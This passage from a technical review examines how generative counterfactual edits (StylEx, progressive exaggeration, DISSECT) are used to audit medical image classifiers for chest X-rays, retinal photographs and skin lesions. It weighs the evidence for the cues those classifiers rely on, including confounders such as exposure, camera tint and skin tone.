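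The panel suspected that exposure is a clue to where the X-ray was taken. A patient who can stand usually has a posteroanterior (PA) X-ray in the radiology department, with the beam entering from the back. A patient who is too ill to stand has an anteroposterior (AP) X-ray in bed, with a portable machine and the beam entering from the front. Portable X-rays vary more in exposure and, according to the panel, are more likely to be overexposed. Sicker patients therefore tend to have darker images, though the darkness is not a sign of disease. Lang and colleagues suggest training separate models for AP and PA images, so that distinguishing the two would not help a classifier.

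Even then, exposure could be useful to a classifier for other reasons. The panel also asked whether exposure differed between clinical sites and regions, and noted that digital X-rays tend to be more exposed than older film. The training images came from two collections in different countries, and the American one contained extra abnormal cases by design. If typical exposure differed between the collections, the classifier could have used it to infer an image's source, much as the pneumonia network described by Geirhos and colleagues used a metal token to identify the hospital.

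### Clavicles, bones and lungs

One attribute found for the classifier that predicts race was the height of the clavicles (collarbones) relative to the tops of the lungs. Higher clavicles lowered the predicted probability that the patient was Black. The panel had expected the opposite effect, because clavicles usually appear higher in AP images, and Black patients in the United States are admitted to hospital more often and so should have more AP images.

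The team then counted the images and found that 68.9% of the X-rays of Black patients in this collection were AP, compared with 75.9% of those of White patients. The direction of the attribute therefore fits the data, although it does not fit what the panel knew about hospital admissions in general. Without the count, the panel might have rejected a reasonable explanation.

The difference is too small to explain much of the classifier's accuracy. A rule based only on whether an image was AP or PA would separate Black patients from all others with an AUC of about 53%, compared with 50% for guessing and 96.1% for the classifier. Clavicle height may also reflect posture or other things besides the view, but the panel's main alternative explanation also fails. A strongly curved upper spine, which often accompanies low bone density, makes the clavicles look lower. Low bone density is less common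 among Black patients than White ones, so this would have linked high clavicles to Black patients. Lang and colleagues do not fully explain the attribute.

More visible ribs, shoulder blades and vertebrae raised the predicted probability that the patient was Black. Denser bones stand out more on an X-ray, and some studies have found higher average bone density among Black people. The panel accepted this as a possible explanation for the cue, but declined to treat it as evidence of a biological difference between races, because nutrition, environment and other unmeasured conditions also affect bone density.

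The last attribute for race was upper-lung volume. Larger volumes lowered the predicted probability of "Black". Large upper lungs can be a sign of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some studies report less of this disease among Black people, but others report that doctors test them for it less often, in which case the recorded rates would be too low. The panel also classed this attribute as a likely confounder.

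### Corneal arcus and the patients who stay

A corneal arcus is a pale ring near the edge of the cornea that becomes more common with age. When the generator thickened the ring, the classifier's predicted probability that the patient was over 60 rose, but its predicted probability of poor blood-sugar control fell.

A thicker arcus lowered the prediction. The clinicians, who first reviewed this attribute without knowing its direction, expected the opposite because an arcus indicates age and diabetes tends to become harder to control over time. Their reasoning is sound for diabetes patients in general.

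Researchers who knew the screening programme explained why. When the programme finds diabetic eye disease that needs treatment, it refers the patient elsewhere, and that patient stops appearing in its photographs. People with poor blood-sugar control are more likely to develop such disease, and older patients have often had more years to develop it, so the older patients who remain are unusually healthy.

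This can reverse the trend. Suppose the programme starts with 1,000 younger patients, 350 of them with poor control, and 1,000 older patients, 400 of them with poor control. Of the patients with poor control, it refers out 35 younger and 200 older ones. That leaves 315 poorly controlled patients among 965 younger ones (33%) and 200 among 800 older ones (25%). Poor control was more common among the older patients at the start, but among those still in the programme it is more common in the younger ones.

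Lang and colleagues plotted HbA1c and rates of diabetic eye disease against age, and the plots supported this explanation. However, they arrived at it after seeing the result, and the plots cannot rule out other causes, such as deaths among the sickest patients. Whatever the cause, a thick arcus might go with worse blood sugar control in a general clinic, where patients with severe disease stay on the list. The classifier would then wrongly treat it as a sign of better control.

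The surprising direction also prompted the team to investigate. If thicker arcus had raised the prediction, the panel would probably have accepted it as a known effect of age, even though the same referrals would have shaped the data. Similar problems may therefore go unnoticed when an attribute matches expectations.

### Pale eyelid margins

A paler eyelid margin (the strip of skin along the lashes) also raised the prediction of poor blood-sugar control. The meibomian glands, which produce the oily layer of the tear film, open along this margin, and disease of these glands is more common in people with diabetes. The panel suggested that the classifier might be detecting subtle signs of gland disease.

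Everyone in the collection had diabetes, so the explanation works only if the gland disease varies with blood sugar among people with diabetes. Lang and colleagues cite evidence that the disease is more severe when blood sugar is raised, but say that the mechanism is poorly understood. Medication, irritants, hygiene and makeup can also affect the eyelid margin, and some of these vary with age and sex. The classifier is the weakest of the eight, and Lang and colleagues warn against using the attribute alone for screening. Researchers could test the explanation by measuring the glands directly in patients of the same age and sex and comparing the results with HbA1c.

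### Visible choroidal vessels and sex

The choroid is a layer of blood vessels behind the retina. The more visible these vessels were at the sides and bottom of the picture, the more likely the classifier was to predict "male". Lang and colleagues report that earlier research on the choroid suggested the opposite. In their discussion, they describe more pigment in the retina and choroid as a cue for "female", which they say is consistent with known sex differences. Both descriptions may refer to the same attribute, because pigment hides the vessels behind it. If so, they present one finding as both contrary to earlier research and supportive of it.

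As possible explanations, the panel suggested that men and women in UK Biobank may differ in myopia, which is associated with a longer eyeball, or in the amount of pigment at the back of the eye. The network had an extra output for age but none for myopia or pigment, so the team could not check whether the edit also changed either.

Studies from Kumejima give some indirect support for the first explanation. The index that Yamashita and colleagues used comes from 42 measurements of each photograph, including the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the colour at nine places. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, an earlier analysis of the same population, found that retinas with a more masculine score tended to belong to longer eyes within each sex. The score therefore reflects eye length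 itself, or something that varies with it, as well as the average difference between the sexes. Longer eyes often have a thinner, stretched retina and choroid, which makes the choroidal vessels easier to see.

In the Kumejima measurements, the area around the optic disc was also greener in women than in men. Women's discs were more oval, and their retinal vessels were closer to the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. A redder fundus in men would be consistent with either more visible choroidal vessels or less pigment, so it does not favour either of the panel's explanations. These measurements do not test the UK Biobank classifier, and the participants were all Japanese adults with healthy eyes.

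A regression on these 42 measurements predicted sex correctly for 80.4% of people over 40. Yamashita and colleagues compare this with 97% for deep learning and conclude that their measurements miss part of the difference between the sexes. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 97% comes from a study's reported AUC of 0.97, which is not the share of people classified correctly. Deep networks probably use information beyond these measurements, but it is unclear how much.

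### Where sex classifiers look, and how well they transfer

Other studies have located the information about sex in different parts of the retina. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that the fovea mattered most to Korot and colleagues' classifier, while Munk and colleagues' classifier drew on the optic disc. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, from August 2025, trained networks on images from patients with diabetic eye disease. The heatmaps highlighted the macula (the area around the fovea) in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. These findings show only where the information lies, so they don't test the choroid result. They are compatible with it, since choroidal vessels can show through in many places.

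Accuracy on new data is a better test of the panel's suspicion that the classifier relies on peculiarities of UK Biobank. Korot and colleagues trained their classifier on 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank. It was right 86.5% of the time on UK Biobank photographs and 78.6% of the time on photographs from elsewhere. A classifier that relied entirely on peculiarities of UK Biobank would have done much worse on the photographs from elsewhere. The drop suggests that some of what it learned did not carry over, although differences in cameras or image quality could have caused the drop even if the link between the retina and sex was the same.

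Munk and colleagues also compared retinal photographs with optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the layers of the retina in depth. Their classifier reached an AUC of 0.80 from photographs, 0.84 from a single cross-section and 0.90 from a full volume. These results make it more likely that men's and women's eyes differ in structure and not just in the colour of their photographs, but they don't show that the difference is in the choroid.

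### Separating the camera from the patient

Cameras produce different colours, so a classifier that appears to detect a patient's traits may be detecting which camera took the picture. If one hospital uses a camera with a redder tint and treats mostly patients of one ethnicity, a network can predict ethnicity from the tint. StylEx doesn't prevent this. It would show an edit that makes the picture redder, and the panel would have to work out whether the redness came from the eye or the camera.

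Müller, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models*, built a StyleGAN2 generator that keeps the two apart. They trained it on healthy retinal photographs from EyePACS, a Californian screening system, whose records included the camera used. The latent vector has three parts: one for a patient attribute (age or ethnicity), one for the camera and one for everything else that distinguishes the patient. Training rewards the first two parts for predicting their own labels and penalises any statistical link between the parts. The penalty uses the distance correlation

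$$\text{dCor}(w_1, w_2) = \frac{\text{dCov}(w_1, w_2)}{\sqrt{\text{dCov}(w_1, w_1)\,\text{dCov}(w_2, w_2)}}$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are two parts of the latent vectors for a batch of photographs. The distance covariance, dCov, is large if photographs that lie far apart in one part also tend to lie far apart in the other. Unlike ordinary correlation, the measure can detect curved relationships, and in theory it is zero only when the two parts are independent.

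Without the penalty, in a simpler model with an encoder but no generator, a classifier could identify the camera from the part reserved for ethnicity with an accuracy 44 percentage points above chance, almost as high as the 47 points from the part reserved for the camera. The penalty reduced this leakage considerably. The full generator separated the parts better even without the penalty, and adding the penalty lowered the leakage into the ethnicity part by a further 7 points on average.

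To check that the edits worked, Müller and colleagues swapped the age parts of different photographs and used an age classifier to sort the results into three groups. Its predictions matched the new ages 66% of the time and the original ages 40% of the time, where chance was 37%. On unedited reconstructions, it was correct 70% of the time. Giving a young person's retina an older age part faded the bright reflections along the large vessels, as aging tends to do. Swapping the ethnicity parts changed the pigmentation, as expected, but sometimes changed the vessels as well.

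A generator like this could help with the choroid question, because an auditor could change the tint of a camera while keeping the patient's pigmentation, or the reverse. However, Müller and colleagues did not include sex, and their method can separate only labelled factors. When two factors were strongly linked in the data, the method did not fully separate them, and photographs of Indian patients still clustered with one model of Canon camera. The generator also reproduced thin vessels inaccurately, so it would be a poor tool for checking whether a blood-pressure classifier responds to narrow arterioles.

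### Editing the vessels directly

Recent methods for retinal counterfactuals often use diffusion models to find small, realistic changes that switch a classifier's prediction to a chosen disease, as *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* does. Changing one measurable property by a known amount is more useful for testing a hypothesis about vessels. *A General Bézier Tree Encoding Counterfactual Framework for Retinal-Vessel-Mediated Disease Analysis* (2026) does this for tortuosity, or how much the vessels wind. It represents the vessels as a tree of curves, increases the winding in steps and generates a photograph for each step.

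In three published examples, the strongest winding setting raised the predicted probability of diabetic retinopathy from below 0.17 to above 0.93. Two classifiers with different architectures both responded more strongly as the winding increased. This graded response is good evidence that the edit changes the score, and because the researchers set the amount of winding themselves, they knew what had changed.

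It is less certain that the classifiers respond to winding as it occurs in patients. The paper's evidence is that heatmaps are brightest on the curved vessels, not on the image border or elsewhere. But the edit changed those vessels, so they would probably be brightest even if the classifiers were reacting to vessels more contorted than any in their training data. A comparison with real patients whose vessels wind by the same amount would be more convincing. With a similar tool for vessel width, researchers could test the panel's interpretations of the smoking and blood-pressure classifiers by widening only the veins or narrowing only the arterioles, within the range found in real eyes.

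## Audit of skin-lesion classifiers with pairs of counterfactual images

The main audit of skin-lesion classifiers used a generator that takes a target classifier score as input and makes whatever changes to the image produce that score. One edit may darken a mole, remove hairs and redden the surrounding skin, so people have to separate the attributes afterwards. A StyleSpace search instead changes one style coordinate at a time.

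### Telling the generator which score to produce

*GANalyze* (2019) moved a trained GAN's images through latent space in the direction that made them more memorable. It did the same for aesthetics and for emotional valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an image feels. These properties have no precise visual definition, so the researchers looked at what changed as the images moved. Object size changed with memorability, for example, and experiments confirmed that the edits affected how well people remembered the images. Because a single direction combines everything that raises a property's score, *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (Kocasari, Bag and colleagues, 2022) looked for several directions for each property.

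Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, trained a new generator for each classifier they wanted to explain. They divided the classifier's range of scores into equal bins. With ten bins, numbered 0 to 9, bin 9 covers scores from 0.9 to 1. The generator takes a photograph $x$ and a target bin $c$, and returns an edited image $G(x,c)$ that should score in that bin. A user can request one bin after another and watch the signs of a disease gradually appear.

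In the version later used for skin lesions, the generator's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \lambda_{GAN}\mathcal{L}_{GAN} + \lambda_f\mathcal{L}_f + \lambda_{rec}\mathcal{L}_{rec}$$

The first term rewards realistic images, as in any GAN. The other two are

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\left(\tilde{b}(c)\,\|\,f(G(x,c))\right)\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - G(x,b)\rVert_1 + \lVert x - G(G(x,c),b)\rVert_1\right]$$

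where $f$ is the classifier, $\tilde{b}(c)$ is the score at the centre of the target bin, and $b$ is the bin of the original photograph. $\mathcal{L}_f$ is large when the edited image misses its target score. The first part of $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$ requires the generator to return the photograph unchanged when the auditor asks for the score it already has. The second part requires a round trip: if the generator edits the image to bin $c$ and then back to bin $b$, the original should reappear. A generator that replaced one mole with a completely different one would have trouble restoring the first.

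StylEx applies the classifier loss only to reconstructions. Here, edited images are passed through both the discriminator and the classifier during training, so the edits are more likely to look real and reach the target. But any change that moves the score toward the target can lower $\mathcal{L}_f$, so an auditor may attribute an effect to a visible change when an invisible one contributed to it.

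### Several paths to the same score

If a classifier responds to two attributes, a generator may reach the target score by changing only one of them, and the auditor would never see the other. To prevent this, Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DISSECT*, gave the generator a choice of $K$ paths to each score. The auditor sets $K$ in advance. An extra network $R$ compares the images before and after an edit and guesses which path produced the change. The generator and $R$ both learn to reduce

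$$\mathcal{L}_r = \text{CE}(e_k, R(x,\bar{x}_k)) + \text{CE}(e_k, R(\bar{x}_k,\tilde{x}_k))$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the image edited along path $k$, $\tilde{x}_k$ is the same image after the return trip, $e_k$ marks the correct path, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when $R$'s prediction is right. If two paths made the same change, $R$ could not distinguish them, so this loss pushes the paths towards different attributes.

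Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested DISSECT on a melanoma classifier. They wrote a program to draw about 2,600 skin images, each 64 pixels wide. A lesion counted as melanoma if it was asymmetrical, had a jagged border, contained different colours or was too large for a 40-pixel square. The program also drew surgical markings, more often on the melanoma images than on the benign ones. DISSECT found separate paths for asymmetry, jagged borders and uneven colour, and another that added surgical markings. When the researchers gave progressive exaggeration several paths but no network $R$, it produced only one vague change. A separately trained network identified the right path from the images with a recall of 75% for DISSECT and less than 1% for the modified progressive exaggeration.

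The images were drawings, and the researchers had built in the link between markings and melanoma. The lesion alone determined the label, so the classifier could have ignored the markings. The extra network rewards any recognisable difference between paths, possibly including changes that do not affect the classifier's output. The test is a useful positive control for finding several attributes, but it provides little evidence about photographs of patients.

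*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a more direct test of whether a classifier relies on surgical ink. Another team compared a skin-cancer classifier's output before and after the skin was marked with violet surgical ink. The classifier, already approved for sale in Europe, relied partly on the ink.

### Five classifiers and two sets of images

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, May 2023) audits five classifiers that help distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions.

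| Classifier | Origin | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known research classifier from 2017 | Dermoscopic and clinical |
| ModelDerm | Research classifier from 2018, of which a later version has European approval | Clinical |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Not published |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app | Not published |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic |

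Dermoscopic images are taken with a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and clinical images with an ordinary camera. DeepDerm predicts whether a lesion is malignant, while the other four classifiers predict specifically whether it is melanoma.

To train a generator, the team needed to backpropagate through each classifier. They extracted the two app classifiers from the Android installation files and rebuilt them in common software. On 1,000 test images, the rebuilt Scanoma's output had a correlation of 0.99 with the original's. The competition winner was too large to audit because it ran 90 networks on eight flipped or rotated copies of each image, or 720 runs per image. The team instead trained a similar model with three networks, which needs 24 runs per image, so the findings describe this smaller model. Its AUC in cross-validation was 0.966, compared with 0.985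 for the winner.

The audit used 20,260 dermoscopic images from the ISIC collection and 889 clinical images from Fitzpatrick17k, which draws on online dermatology atlases. Both sets contained only melanomas and lesions that resemble them, such as moles. Tissue analysis had confirmed the diagnosis for 13,072 of the dermoscopic images. The diagnoses in Fitzpatrick17k were less reliable, but its images showed a wider range of skin tones. The team also tested the five classifiers on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics that could not have been in their training data, and all five performed poorly.

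The clinical images would have been difficult for StyleGAN, which has to rebuild the whole scene from a latent vector. One photograph may show a forearm on a blanket and the next an ear in shadow, and 889 images contain few examples of each. DeGrave and colleagues avoid much of this problem, though they do not give it as the reason for their choice of generator. Its architecture comes from CycleGAN, a network that converts one kind of image into another, so it can leave the layout of the photograph largely intact. Such networks are poor at making large changes of shape, so the audit could have missed a classifier's response to the size of a lesion.

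The audit used ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and image set. Each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor.

### Removing a reward for irrelevant edits

In the original version of progressive exaggeration, the discriminator receives an image and a target bin, and tests whether the image looks like real ones that the classifier scores in that bin. Suppose lesions with low scores tend to be on hairy skin, although the classifier does not respond to hair. The generator can then pass this test by adding hair to every image it generates for a low bin, and a dermatologist would wrongly conclude that hair lowers the score.

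DeGrave and colleagues therefore stopped giving the discriminator the bin, so that its output depends only on whether an image looks real. To test the change, they trained a classifier on ordinary lesion images, then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generators. The classifier's training images had no such dot, so the classifier was unlikely to rely on it. When changing an image to shift the classifier's score, the generator trained with the original discriminator altered the dot, but the one trained with the new discriminator did not.

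The test shows that the old design could indicate a dependence that did not exist, and that the new one avoided this error in this case. But DeGrave and colleagues conclude that every attribute that differs within a pair matters to the classifier. A test with one planted dot is weak evidence for this broader claim. A discriminator that receives only the image can still penalize unusual combinations of attributes. If dark lesions usually appear on sun-damaged skin, for example, the generator might add brown spots just to make a darkened lesion look natural.

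The original method gave the reconstruction loss a weight of 100, at which the edits were hard to see. The team lowered the weight in steps to 3, at which people could see the edits but the images still resembled the originals. When the team trained Scanoma's generator three separate times, the main changes in their example images stayed the same.

### How two dermatologists compared the images

For each photograph, the generator made a "benign" version with a target score of 0.05 and a "malignant" version with a target score of 0.95. In one example, Scanoma scored the original 0.82, the benign version 0.08 and the malignant version 0.94. The benign version had a paler lesion and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin. Both images in a pair come from the generator, so a slight blur that it adds to every image would not be mistaken for a cause of the difference in scores.

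The team kept a pair only if the classifier put its two images on opposite sides of the decision threshold and neither dermatologist saw obvious artefacts. To compare the five classifiers fairly, they used a photograph only if its pairs passed for all of them. This left 92 clinical photographs, and they chose 100 dermoscopic ones to get a similar number, making 960 pairs across the five classifiers. The screening improves the comparison but favours photographs that every generator could edit well, and these may be simpler than the ones people take at home.

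Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, examined the pairs independently. The software shuffled the pairs from all the classifiers together and put the malignant version on the left or right at random. The panel that reviewed StylEx's attributes, by contrast, saw the classifier's prediction beside the images. For each pair, the dermatologists chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then listed every difference they noticed, at first in their own words. After each had examined 100 pairs, the team grouped these descriptions into a menu, to which the dermatologists could still add. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so the whole task would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

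The team then calculated how often the dermatologists had noted each attribute. They assigned an attribute a direction if it was stronger in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one, or the reverse. This frequency does not measure how much the attribute changes the score, because dermatologists note an easily visible change more often than a subtle one, even if the subtle one has a larger effect. The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute mattered and in which direction, but differed in how often they noted it.

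### Lesion colour and pattern

For every classifier and both kinds of image, the two images in a pair differed most often in the darkness of the lesion. The table shows the next three attributes for each classifier, from the rankings in DeGrave's thesis.

| Classifier | Dermoscopic images | Clinical images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Irregular pigment network, pink surrounding skin, fine vessels in surrounding skin | Dark surrounding skin, number of colours in lesion, uneven pigment |
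| ModelDerm | Redness of lesion, skin grooves, hair | Redness of lesion, redness of surrounding skin, pink surrounding skin |
| Scanoma | Irregular pigment network, number of colours in lesion, skin grooves | Number of colours in lesion, uneven pigment, redness of surrounding skin |
| SSCD | Irregular pigment network, patchiness, number of colours in lesion | Dark surrounding skin, redness of surrounding skin, brown spots |
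| SIIM-ISIC | Pink surrounding skin, blue-white veil, redness of surrounding skin | Dark surrounding skin, darker image overall, browner lesion |

Much of what the classifiers relied on matches what dermatologists look for. They generally treated darker lesions and a larger number of colours as signs of melanoma. In dermoscopic images, they also treated an irregular pigment network, a mesh of brown lines, as a sign. SIIM-ISIC's pairs showed the most prominent blue-white veils, a fairly specific sign of melanoma in which blue pigment lies beneath a whitish haze.

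Unlike the other classifiers, ModelDerm did not treat a darker lesion as evidence of melanoma in the usual way on dermoscopic images, which its training data did not include. In one published case, it labelled a melanoma benign, and the generator raised its melanoma score by making the lesion paler, adding redness and removing hair. A dermatologist would not normally take a paler lesion as a sign of melanoma.

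ModelDerm also disagreed with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. ModelDerm's values on dermoscopic images were negative, so a classifier can respond to familiar signs and still weigh them badly. Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists on both image sets, although other classifiers were more accurate.

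Scanoma made some errors that a doctor might make. It called a harmless lesion malignant partly because the lesion was dark and had an irregular pigment network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy. Scanoma raised another false alarm partly because the skin around the lesion lacked a prominent net-like texture, and the dermatologists had no medical justification for that.

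Before turning to generated images, the team tried three kinds of heatmap but learned little from them except that the classifier might be relying on the lesion.

### Conflicting responses to the surrounding skin

The classifiers differed more in how they responded to the skin around the lesion. Brown spots raised the melanoma score of some classifiers and lowered that of others. More textured skin lowered the scores of Scanoma and ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, but the dermatologists rarely noted it for the other three. Hair usually counted as benign in dermoscopic images but could count towards melanoma in clinical ones. The effect of redness and fine vessels varied between classifiers and could reverse between dermoscopic and clinical images for the same classifier.

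A classifier could pick up such cues from its training set. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the audit's senior authors, suggests that a collection might contain many melanomas on hairy skin, which would explain why a classifier treats hair as a sign of melanoma. The common dermoscopic pattern would need the opposite imbalance, with more hair around the harmless lesions. The audit did not count hairs in the training images, and nobody outside the companies knows which images the two apps were trained on.

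Some of these cues may have medical value. Hair and skin grooves give clues to where on the body a lesion is, and brown spots can indicate sun exposure. According to the 2023 preprint, no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes brown spots. However, a later study discussed in DeGrave's thesis found sun damage around melanomas more often than around harmless moles. A classifier that treats brown spots as a sign of melanoma may therefore have learned a real association, but that would not justify treating them as a sign of a harmless lesion.

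Reliance on pinkness is harder to justify, because the pink often covered the whole image evenly, which suggests a change in lighting or the camera's colour balance rather than inflamed skin. SIIM-ISIC also responded to darker images and, in clinical photographs, to cooler colours. DeGrave and colleagues suspect that these dependences come from differences in how people took or processed the training images. Because of them, a classifier could give different answers about the same mole under different lighting.

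### Shifting the colour of real images

Most of the attributes are difficult to change without a generator. For example, it is hard to remove an irregular pigment network from a photograph without altering anything else. Colour is easier to change, because a short formula can shift the tint of every pixel. DeGrave and colleagues used such a formula to check the finding about pinkness.

They converted all 20,260 dermoscopic images to CIELUV, a colour system that stores lightness in one number, $L^*$, and tint in two others, $u^*$ and $v^*$. They left the lightness alone and added the same offset to the tint of every pixel:

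$$(u^*, v^*) \rightarrow (u^* + 20\cos\theta,\; v^* + 20\sin\theta)$$

The angle $\theta$ sets the hue, so moving around the circle tints the image pink, yellow, green and blue in turn. The team chose the distance of 20 by eye, to make the tint visible but still plausible. They ran each classifier on the original and shifted images and averaged the change in score.

The scores changed in the same directions as they did for the generated pairs. Pinker images received lower malignancy scores from DeepDerm and higher ones from Scanoma. The largest average change for any classifier and hue was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score. A fall of that size would take a score of 0.60 below a threshold of 0.50. DeGrave also reports consistent results from two other ways of shifting colour, with largest changes of 0.13 and 0.18.

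This experiment is the strongest evidence in the audit because it uses real images, so an invisible pattern added by a generator cannot explain the result. It also supports reading "pink skin" as a tint across the whole image, since the formula tints the lesion and the skin alike. Finally, it shows that how often the dermatologists noted an attribute is a poor guide to the size of its effect. They noted pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of dermoscopic pairs, but DeepDerm's score changed the most.

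The check covers one attribute out of dozens. It makes the other findings more believable, since the same generators and dermatologists produced them, but hair, skin texture and brown spots were not checked separately. A clinic could check hair, at least, by photographing a lesion before and after shaving the skin around it.

### Skin tone or lighting

In clinical images, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference overall, and it always counted towards melanoma. This could mean that the classifiers give higher melanoma scores to people with dark skin, or that they respond to dim lighting.

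The brightness of a point in a photograph of skin depends roughly on the light falling on the skin multiplied by the share the skin reflects. Skin that reflects 60% of the light, under a lamp at half strength, gives $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. Skin that reflects 30%, under the same lamp at full strength, gives $1 \times 0.3 = 0.3$. When a generator darkens the skin in a photograph, the result is therefore consistent with either dimmer light or darker skin. The dermatologists could sometimes narrow down the explanation because the darkening was confined to a shadow or to the rim of the lesion, where it made the lesion look larger. In other pairs, the darkening spread evenly over the skin.

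The training procedure may have added to the ambiguity. Because the dataset was small, the team randomly brightened and darkened images while training the generators. This probably trained the discriminator to classify darker images as real, which would make it easy for the generator to vary overall darkness.

DeGrave and colleagues tried to settle the question by changing the brightness of the clinical images directly, in three ways. Unlike the colour shifts, these gave conflicting results, possibly because the methods affect contrast differently. If a lesion has a brightness of 0.2 and the skin 0.6, halving both leaves the skin three times as bright as the lesion, while subtracting 0.1 from both leaves it five times as bright. A classifier that responds to contrast could therefore react to the subtraction but barely to the halving.

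The preprint nevertheless presents the finding as insight into how bias against dark skin arises, and says that the method uncovered this bias without a targeted search. DeGrave's thesis reports the same image counts and colour-shift result but interprets them more cautiously. It describes several ways in which unequal performance might arise, and calls for further studies of the link between skin tone and how people take the images.

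Even if the classifiers respond only to lighting, patients with dark skin could still be worse off. Camera makers have often tuned exposure and colour for light skin, so photographs of dark skin are more likely to be badly exposed. A flash can also leave reflections, which affected some scores too. The SIIM-ISIC classifier, whose pairs showed the darkening most prominently, was trained mostly on images of light skin. To tell whether the classifiers respond to lighting or to skin tone, researchers would need to photograph the same lesions under several measured levels of light, in patients with a wide range of skin tones.

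## Whether the attributes found are the ones the classifier uses

Suppose an audit concludes that a cat-or-dog classifier relies on pupil size. This conclusion combines several claims, some of which may be wrong. People may agree that an edit enlarges the pupils even if the classifier ignores them. The classifier's score may fall because the edit also brightened the eyes. Or pupil size may matter, but less than something the audit missed.

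| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| People can recognise the edit | Viewers who do not know what the classifier predicts describe the change in the same way |
| The edit moves the classifier | Scores with and without the edit, on photographs that played no part in the search |
| The named attribute moved it | The same effect when the attribute changes by other means and everything else stays fixed |
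| The list of attributes is complete | A generator that can draw every cue the classifier uses, and a search that finds cues of every kind |

Showing that the edit changes the classifier's output is the easiest step, since the auditor only has to run the classifier. The auditor needs to test the edit on new photographs because the search keeps the largest of several thousand measured effects, and the largest effect in any sample tends to be partly due to chance.

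### Recognising the edit

*Explaining in Style* reports two tests of whether people can recognise the edits. In the first, participants watched four animations, each showing one attribute changing in a picture. The two on the left showed the same attribute, and participants had to pick which of the two on the right also showed it. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Classifier | StylEx coordinates | Coordinates from Wu's ranking |
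|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.96 | 0.783 |
| Perceived age | 0.983 | 0.85 |
| Sick/healthy leaves | 0.916 | 0.91 |
| Cats/dogs | 0.933 | 0.65 |

These scores show that each edit looks similar from one picture to the next and different from the other edits, but not that the classifier responds to what people saw. On leaves, participants recognised both sets of edits about equally well, although editing the coordinates from Wu's ranking rarely changed the classifier's decision.

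In the second test, other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For one coordinate of the age classifier, everyone used "glasses". All but one of the StylEx coordinates had a word that appeared in every description, compared with fewer than half of the coordinates from Wu's ranking. This test is better evidence for the names than a matching test, because a person can match two animations without being able to say what changed.

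The naming test covered only faces, cats and dogs, because lay participants know them well. Neither test included retinal photographs. In their medical study, Lang and colleagues found that experts could see some changes in the animations that they could not clearly describe or explain. They do not report how often this happened. An attribute without a name can still have a large effect on a classifier, so an audit should list it as unexplained.

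In the user study in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, ophthalmology experts could hardly tell retinal images made by a diffusion model from real ones. An edited image that looks this realistic may still differ from the original in several ways at once, so realism doesn't show which attributes the classifier uses.

### Counterfactuals against a plain grid of images

Instead of using edited pictures, an auditor could sort ordinary ones by classifier score and look for a pattern. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, using a classifier whose biases they had planted.

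One study used generated pictures of two imaginary animals built from blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. Leg position distinguishes the two except in a narrow middle range. In that range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so learning colour could help the classifier tell them apart. Block shape was also correlated with the class, but only outside the middle range. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

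The counterfactuals came from an invertible neural network, which can turn its internal features back into an image exactly, so the classifier needs no separate generator. If $\varphi(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$, the classifier's logit and the counterfactual are

$$f(x) = w^\top \varphi(x) + b, \qquad \tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x) + \alpha w)$$

and the logit changes by exactly $\alpha w^\top w$. Each row of pictures showed one animal at several values of $\alpha$. The alternative was a grid of 50 unedited pictures in five columns, ordered by logit. A third group saw concept explanations, which highlight image regions that the network treats as similar.

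The study recruited 240 people and kept 192 after excluding poor responses. Each person judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier.

| Attribute | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 100% | 85.9% |
| Animal colour | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% |
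| All five | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant. People shown concept explanations did much worse, with about 32% correct, where guessing would give 50%. Counterfactuals did help people find the colour bias, which is hard to see in a grid because both animals come in both colours. Sixt and colleagues had not planned the comparisons of single attributes, so these are less reliable than the overall result.

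Moving along $w$ changed the background slightly, by 0.045, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Twenty-one people noticed the background change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. Changing only the background did move the logit, by a median of 0.52, almost as much as changing the block shape (0.58). But the direction was unpredictable, so Sixt and colleagues counted the background as irrelevant and those 12 answers as wrong.

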